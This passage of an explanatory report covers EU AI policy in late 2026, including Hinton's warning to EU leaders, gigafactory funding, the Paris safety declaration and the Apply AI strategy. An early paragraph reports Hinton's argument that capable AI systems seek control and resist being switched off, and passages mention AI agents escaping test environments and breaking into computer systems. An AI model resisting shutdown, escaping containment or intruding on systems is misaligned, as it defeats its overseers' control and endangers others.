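The Danish tabloid B.T. had gone further that afternoon, reporting in the headline of Sanganee's *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026) that Hinton was warning AI will kill us in three years. The quotation under his photograph was only that he had been telling people these systems are becoming cleverer than us and that we should be really worried. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, so the headline is more likely to be an exaggeration than evidence that he has greatly changed his mind.

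B.T. also reported that Hinton would warn the leaders about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Hinton has argued for years that a system given almost any goal has reason to seek more control and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. People might stop a system of roughly human ability from doing this, but he doubts they could stop one much better than they are at planning and persuasion. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think developers can design systems without such drives. The incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments do not settle the disagreement, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as purely hypothetical.

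### The money for gigafactories

The most concrete subject was a set of data centres the EU had promised but not yet built. In February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a scheme to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, a figure that includes both public money and the private money it is supposed to attract. Companies and investors were to provide €150 billion and the EU €50 billion. Of the total, €20 billion was for gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI processors each.

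Companies were interested at first, and by June 2025 the Commission had received 76 preliminary proposals from 16 countries. The proposals were not binding, and the EU still had to change the rules of EuroHPC, its supercomputing body, before it could support sites of this size. On the morning of the leaders' meeting in November 2026, Stanciuc wrote that the plan had "yet to fully take off" after months of delays and funding trouble.

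She attributed the delay to a dispute among governments over how much the EU should spend on competitiveness in its budget for 2028 to 2034. The current budget ends in 2027, but a gigafactory takes years to build and needs customers for years afterwards. Investors will want to know how much public money to expect, and the Commission cannot promise any from the next budget until it is agreed.

The Commission proposed that budget in July 2025, at almost €2 trillion over seven years. It includes €409 billion for a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would pay for research and for industries such as digital technology, defence and clean energy. Every government can veto the budget. Countries that pay in more than they receive, such as Germany and the Netherlands, want a smaller total. Others want to protect payments to farmers and poorer regions, which have long taken up most of the budget.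 If both groups get what they want, the new fund is the obvious thing to cut.

New sources of EU revenue would ease the problem, but governments disagree about those too. In an April letter, reposted on pressclub.be by the Brussels press club, Costa raised these sources and described the next budget as the "main instrument" for common strategic action. On 10 June Cyprus presented the first "negotiating box", a draft that sets out the choices for leaders to settle. According to Agence Europe's *MFF, competitiveness, Ukraine and Middle East on agenda for European Council*, Costa wanted the leaders' discussion that month to guide Ireland's work and make a deal possible by the end of the year.

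Ireland therefore had a more practical influence on European AI through the budget talks than through either event in Dublin, because its officials took over the draft in July. They had national interests at stake, since Ireland pays more into the EU budget than it gets back and its farmers rely heavily on EU payments.

Von der Leyen told the leaders' meeting that the Commission was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the fullest public account of the outcome. The original plan had been for up to five, with €20 billion. The average per site has barely changed, from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion, so the extra money would mostly pay for two more sites.

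She also estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. That is more than the Commission proposed for the entire Competitiveness Fund, which has many other purposes. Even if the governments approved the fund in full, most of the €500 billion would have to come from private investors or national budgets.

### What the leaders agreed on AI

The leaders do not appear to have made any binding decision on AI, and they adopted no joint declaration on it, so what they agreed has to be inferred from Costa's remarks afterwards. He said Europe needed to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment. He also said the next budget, especially the Competitiveness Fund, would play a decisive role. On safety, he stressed supervision and international cooperation.

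These remarks are the chairman's summary and do not bind the governments. The 27 leaders could easily support more investment because nobody had asked them how much they would pay. Xinhua reported no sign that the countries opposed to a larger budget changed their position in Dublin.

Costa and the others instead set out where the discussion would continue.

| Subject | Result in Dublin | Next step |
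|---|---|---|
| Paying for technological sovereignty | Von der Leyen's estimate of at least €500 billion | A financing proposal from her at the leaders' next meeting |
| European Competitiveness Fund | Costa's support, but no agreed amount | Talks on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Cooperation among European technology companies | Announcement by Emmanuel Macron, the French president | A meeting in Paris on 2 December, with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, as co-host |
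| Supervision and international governance of AI | General support from Costa | Another discussion by the leaders in February 2027 |
| AI's effects on society | Discussion with Hinton | A central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit |

The leaders' next scheduled summit was on 26 and 27 November, so von der Leyen had promised her proposal within two weeks, while safety had to wait three months. Macron was the most impatient of the leaders in public. In a post on X, he called for faster decisions and said European AI companies should be able to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Customers may be the cheapest of these to provide, because governments already buy a lot of software and could buy more from European companies without waiting for the EU budget.

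### How far Ukraine took up the day

Costa had invited the leaders to talk about AI. By the time they met, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed both AI and support for Ukraine. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, was in Dublin for Thursday's summit. The American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner flew there to see him after holding talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Their talks with Zelensky in the same city would have made it hard for Costa to keep the leaders from discussing Ukraine.

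The EU had yet to settle who would represent Europe in peace negotiations, the subject of the headline of Euronews' *Irlanda* (2026) that morning. On Friday afternoon Costa announced that the European team would consist of the EU institutions and five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Von der Leyen specified that the institutions were the European Council and the Commission. The leaders left Ukraine's financing for 2027 to the November summit.

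No timetable of the discussions seems to be public, so it is unclear how long the leaders spent on Ukraine, but that discussion produced the clearest decision of the day. A war on the EU's border justifies giving Ukraine priority, and choosing negotiators is also easier than agreeing on who should pay for seven data centres.

### Competitiveness and safety

Competitiveness was the official theme of the October summit, and Stanciuc described the agenda for the leaders' November meeting as "competitiveness first". Two of Costa's three subjects were about making Europe stronger in AI, and the third was about governing it.

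But Costa gave safety a more definite place than the Irish government had. At the RDS, the warnings came from people who worked for AI developers, such as Brad Smith and the Google DeepMind co-founder quoted by The Irish Times. Costa gave one of the two guest places to Hinton, a scientist known for his warnings about AI. Hinton, who had no AI model to sell, had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

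The difference in results is smaller. The leaders' meeting produced estimates in the billions for computing power, but no proposal for testing models or preventing another escape from a test environment. Employees were no better represented than in October. Jobs were one of Hinton's subjects, but no trade unionist was among the guests.

There is no evidence that the October speeches influenced Costa's choice of agenda. Both events followed a year of incidents with AI agents, which would have been reason enough to put safety on the programme of any AI meeting.

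### The Paris Call

Some of the same leaders had made more specific promises about safety four days earlier. On 9 November Macron's government gathered signatures for the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format
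- share information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI
- give whistleblowers confidential ways to report serious risks.

The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Their most useful promise was to have a way of shutting models down, including during training and internal use, when the incidents of 2026 happened. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties.

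The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But The Next Web reported six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

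Ireland and 23 other EU members are not on the Dutch list. The Irish government does not seem to have explained its absence. It probably did not find the text too strict, because Martin had endorsed a call for mandatory testing before release in September. France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not join that September statement but later signed in Paris, where the promise on testing was weaker.

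## European AI Innovation Month and its close in Brussels, 17 November

European AI Innovation Month ended with a conference in Brussels four days after the EU's leaders met in Dublin. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission had announced the month at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the Commission and the Irish presidency then organised it together. The Commission's early notice, *European AI Innovation Month*, promised a "coherent narrative" covering political vision, research and the use of AI in industry. The three main conferences addressed these subjects in that order.

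Ireland contributed the opening summit at the RDS, and the Commission's AI Office organised the close in Brussels. The events mainly shared a name, a calendar and a website. The Commission ran the website, as well as an online exhibition meant to link the conferences. Ireland paid for its own summit and the Commission presumably paid for the one in Brussels. They do not appear to have published a joint budget.

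### Which events belonged to the month

The European Commission's official web page for the month, *European AI Innovation Month*, lists three "flagship summits". Other organisations could add smaller "partner events". According to the Commission's *Call for Partner Events*, members of the Apply AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for companies, researchers and others interested in AI, proposed these events in a short survey. The Commission chose among the proposals and put the selected events on a map.

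Several other meetings about AI took place in Europe between the same dates.

| Date | Event | Place in the month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | International AI Summit, Dublin | Flagship, official opening |
| 15 October | AI in Science Summit | Flagship |
| 15 October | EU Digital Diplomacy Network, Dublin | Not a flagship |
| Early November | Tallinn Digital Summit | Not a flagship |
| 13 November | EU leaders' AI meeting, Dublin | Not a flagship |
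| 17 November | Apply AI Summit, Brussels and online | Flagship, official close |

The Digital Diplomacy Network consists of diplomats who handle technology for the EU and its member states. Their informal meeting in Dublin was at most a partner event, and probably not even that, because the Commission wanted partner events to widen the public conversation about AI.

The Tallinn Digital Summit was a more plausible partner, but Estonia has held it since 2017 and did not need the month as a reason to hold it. In the remarks the Anglo Celt reported, Niamh Smyth used her visit to promote Ireland's own programmes, including its Digital Ireland strategy. She also said that AI was "not simply a technology agenda" and was about better outcomes for people and communities.

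António Costa announced the leaders' meeting on 3 November, The Brussels Times reported. European AI Innovation Month had begun almost three weeks earlier, so the organisers could not have planned it around the meeting.

### A separate summit for scientists

The AI in Science Summit took place the day after the RDS event. The Commission expected scientists, investors, industry leaders and policymakers to discuss how AI is changing scientific discovery. The programme combined political sessions with workshops on particular scientific fields, and the organisers wanted these to lead to more investment and better policy.

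At the first summit of this kind, in Copenhagen in November 2025, the EU launched a pilot of RAISE, a scheme that gives scientists computing power, data and funding for work with AI. The results of the 2026 summit are less clear.

The calendar may partly explain the lack of academics on stage at the RDS. The Irish organisers may have thought that scientists would have their own event the next day. But that event was about using AI to do science, so it did not make up for the absence of researchers who study AI's effects on jobs or rights.

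### The Apply AI strategy

The Brussels conference marked the first anniversary of the Apply AI strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan to get companies and public services to use more AI. The strategy covers the public sector and ten others, including healthcare, energy, manufacturing and defence. When the Commission adopted the plan, it said it would commit about €1 billion, mostly from existing EU programmes.

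The best-known part of the strategy is an "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make an important decision, while weighing its benefits and risks.

Most of the practical help is for small and medium-sized companies, and it comes through European Digital Innovation Hubs. These are EU-backed centres where a company can get advice and training and try out technology before buying it. Ireland's hub for AI is CeADAR, based at University College Dublin. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy Enhancing opportunities for European startups and SMEs* describes several additions to the hubs' work:

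- AI developers would share their models with the hubs, which would promote them in important sectors. The Commission planned to invite developers to take part by mid-2026.
- Each hub would specialise further, so that its advice suited the companies it served.
- Companies would get a self-assessment tool to judge how ready they were for the market and to find funding.

A small dairy that wants cameras to spot badly sealed packaging probably employs nobody who can compare AI systems, and a supplier's salesperson is not a neutral adviser. A hub with experience in food production could show the dairy a suitable model, help test it on the dairy's own packages and point to a grant. This approach is sensible because EU companies that have considered AI and decided against it most often say they lack the expertise, according to surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

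The strategy also supports building AI in Europe. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund a single project that will train a large European model. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents the competition as a way to develop "sovereign" models. Backing one project concentrates the money, but it makes the whole effort depend on the judges choosing well.

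As with Ireland's AI accelerator, wider use of AI can conflict with the aim of depending less on foreign suppliers. A company that wants to adopt AI quickly will usually choose the best product available today, which is often American, rather than wait for a European model.

The EU's spending on the Apply AI strategy so far is difficult to estimate. On 15 January 2026 the Commission opened calls for research projects worth €307.3 million, according to *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Of this, €221.8 million was for trustworthy AI and data services, but that sum also covered robotics, quantum technologies, photonics (technology based on light) and virtual worlds, so only part of it supports the strategy.

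The strategy has support beyond the technology industry. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil-society groups, endorsed it in January. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) called for "swift, concrete action", especially for smaller companies, and said Europe should compete on reliability and trust. The Irish government used much the same argument for its summit. In the Dublin dispute, Irish unions had to campaign for the formal chance to comment on AI policy that unions at EU level had through the committee.

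### How many companies use AI

Estimates of AI use in Europe differ widely. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the figure for European organisations at 91% in the same year, according to a Newsweek article (2026) about the magazine's own AI awards.

| Survey | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU businesses with at least ten employees | 13.5% in 2024 | 20% in 2025 |
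| Eurostat, Irish businesses with at least ten employees | 8% in 2023 | 15% in 2024 |
| Stanford's AI Index, European organisations | 80% in 2024 | 91% in 2025 |

The surveys differ mostly in their respondents. Eurostat's figures come from large samples chosen to represent all businesses above its size limit, most of which are small. The AI Index has usually taken its figures from the consultancy McKinsey's survey of managers, many of whom work for large companies. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 55% of large companies used AI, compared with 17% of small ones.

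Ireland has a similar gap between surveys. Trinity College's business school and Microsoft reported in 2025 that 91% of the organisations they surveyed used AI in some form, up from 49% a year earlier. The 91% probably includes many workplaces where a few employees use a free chatbot. Eurostat's 15% is a better guide to how many ordinary Irish companies had adopted AI by 2024, although it is old for such a fast-moving technology.

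Neither kind of survey measures how much a company benefits from AI. A manufacturer that runs its whole factory with AI and a solicitor's office that uses it to edit letters both count as users.

The EU's main numerical target is older than the Apply AI strategy. Under its Digital Decade programme, the EU wants 75% of companies to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. A company needs to use only one of these to count, so in principle the EU could reach 75% through cloud computing alone. A separate target for AI, broken down by company size, would make it much easier to judge whether the strategy is working.

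### The Apply AI Summit

The European Commission held the Apply AI Summit on Tuesday 17 November at the EGG, an events venue in Brussels. The day before, the Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* forecast that nearly 1,000 policymakers, researchers and people from start-ups and industry would attend. Another 2,500 could follow part of the programme online. The online platform was to stay open until 20 November, three days after European AI Innovation Month officially ended.

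Admission was more open than at the invitation-only summit in Dublin. Anyone could apply for a place until 13 November, although the Commission warned that places were limited.

Virkkunen was the host and keynote speaker. She was also to present the first Apply AI Startup Award to three European companies that develop AI for the strategy's sectors. Ten finalists were to pitch their products during the day. Participants could visit an exhibition in between, and a two-hour reception followed the closing remarks.

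After an opening panel, most of the day consisted of 16 parallel 45-minute sessions. The draft agenda on the European Commission's *Apply AI Summit* web page arranged them as follows.

| Start | Sessions held at the same time |
|---|---|
| 11:15 | Energy; public administration; frontier AI; cybersecurity |
| 14:00 | The AI Act and innovation; robotics; healthcare; environment and climate |
| 15:00 | Workforce; agriculture and food; media; AI safety |
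| 16:15 | Mobility; electronic communications; manufacturing; defence |

Each of the ten sectors had one session, as did public administration. The other five sessions covered subjects that affect every sector. This format covered the strategy more thoroughly than a day of keynotes could have, and it gave the topic of work 45 minutes, compared with ten minutes at the RDS.

The timetable also had some unfortunate clashes. A hospital manager could attend the session on healthcare or the one on the AI Act, but not both, although medical AI often falls under the Act's strictest rules. The workforce session clashed with the one on AI safety. The sessions on frontier AI and cybersecurity were also at the same time, although the most advanced models had broken into other people's computer systems during tests that year. Someone protecting a power station from such models would have had good reason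 to attend both, as well as the session on energy.

The Commission promised no new money or legislation in its announcement on the eve of the summit. Few English-language news outlets seem to have reported on the day itself, so it is unclear which start-ups won, whether Virkkunen announced anything else on stage or whether anyone protested outside. The Commission sponsored one of the previews, Tech.eu's *Apply AI Summit brings Europe’s push for real-world AI adoption to Brussels* (2026), so that article is not evidence that journalists found the event important.

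### The case against "AI first"

Six weeks before the Brussels summit opened, Virginia Dignum criticised it in *Apply AI*, an essay on her own website that called the "AI first policy" the wrong starting point (Dignum, 2026). Dignum is a professor at Umeå University in Sweden and belonged to the expert group that defined trustworthy AI for the Commission in 2019.

Dignum wants organisations to begin with what she calls "Question Zero": what are they trying to achieve, for whom, and is AI the right means at all? She accepts that the strategy mentions risks as well as benefits. But she objects that a default in favour of AI leaves doubters to prove their case, when the organisation that wants to use the system should have to justify it.

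She gives two examples of what can go wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings from their annual income and sent debt notices to people who often owed nothing.

Both examples support her point about the burden of proof, because the people accused had to show that the system was wrong. They are weaker evidence against the Commission's strategy, since Robodebt relied on simple averaging and both governments introduced their systems years before anyone in Brussels proposed an "AI first policy". An official who follows that policy properly would still have to weigh the risks. But a busy official may remember the slogan and forget to weigh them, and this is likely enough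 to make the slogan a poor choice.

European law already puts some of the burden where Dignum wants it. The AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. On 16 November, the day before the summit, the Commission asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments. A good questionnaire could make an organisation reconsider, but the duty covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed it.

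Dignum also objected to the programme. She wrote that the Commission had put "trustworthy, human-centric" in the summit's tagline, but that the AI Act, the workforce and safety had only one parallel session each. Healthcare and manufacturing also had only one session each, so the criticism is a little unfair. But someone interested only in one industry could spend the whole day there without hearing much about safeguards. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *European AI Innovation Month*, on an EU website, had presented the month as a commitment to "regulatory excellence" as well as innovation, but only one of the 16 parallel sessions in Brussels named the AI Act.

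Dignum's third criticism concerns sovereignty. She welcomes the strategy's preference for European and open-source products but argues that a European label is not enough. A system hosted in Europe may still depend on foreign infrastructure and on a model that only its developer can inspect. Some developers call a model open when they release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) but not its training data or documentation. She wants public buyers to check whether they could inspect a system, adapt it and switch to another supplier. Governments could use these checks to carry out the promises about "effective control" that they made in the Dublin Declaration.

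### Evidence that the month made a difference

The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation of the month or said how it would judge success. Attendance figures would not show whether anyone who came then used AI, invested in a company or changed a policy.

Adoption statistics will not show how much effect the month's five weeks of conferences had either. Eurostat surveys companies once a year, so the 2027 survey will be the first to include any effect. Adoption was already rising quickly, from 13.5% to 20% in a single year, and much of that was probably due to better and cheaper products. The 2027 figure will very likely be higher again, but nobody will be able to tell how much of the increase came from the conferences.

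The Commission could get better evidence from the hubs by comparing small companies that got help through the strategy with similar companies that applied but did not get it. After two years, it would know whether the companies that got help used more AI and whether they were more productive. That would test the strategy, which matters more than the events that promoted it.

The main EU funding for the strategy was separate from European AI Innovation Month. The Commission opened its research calls in January and the competition for a European model in February. Von der Leyen gave her latest estimate for gigafactories at the leaders' meeting, which was not one of the flagship events.

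Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) reported that on 18 November, the day after the month closed, a group of technology leaders asked the EU to reserve money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget. They included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the chief executives of ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software. Some of the signatories' companies could benefit from such spending. No conference during the month had the power to grant their request.

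The Commission called this the "first" European AI Innovation Month, so it probably hopes to hold another. If the next one is held on the same dates in 2027, the Commission's partner will be Greece, which takes over the Council presidency that July.
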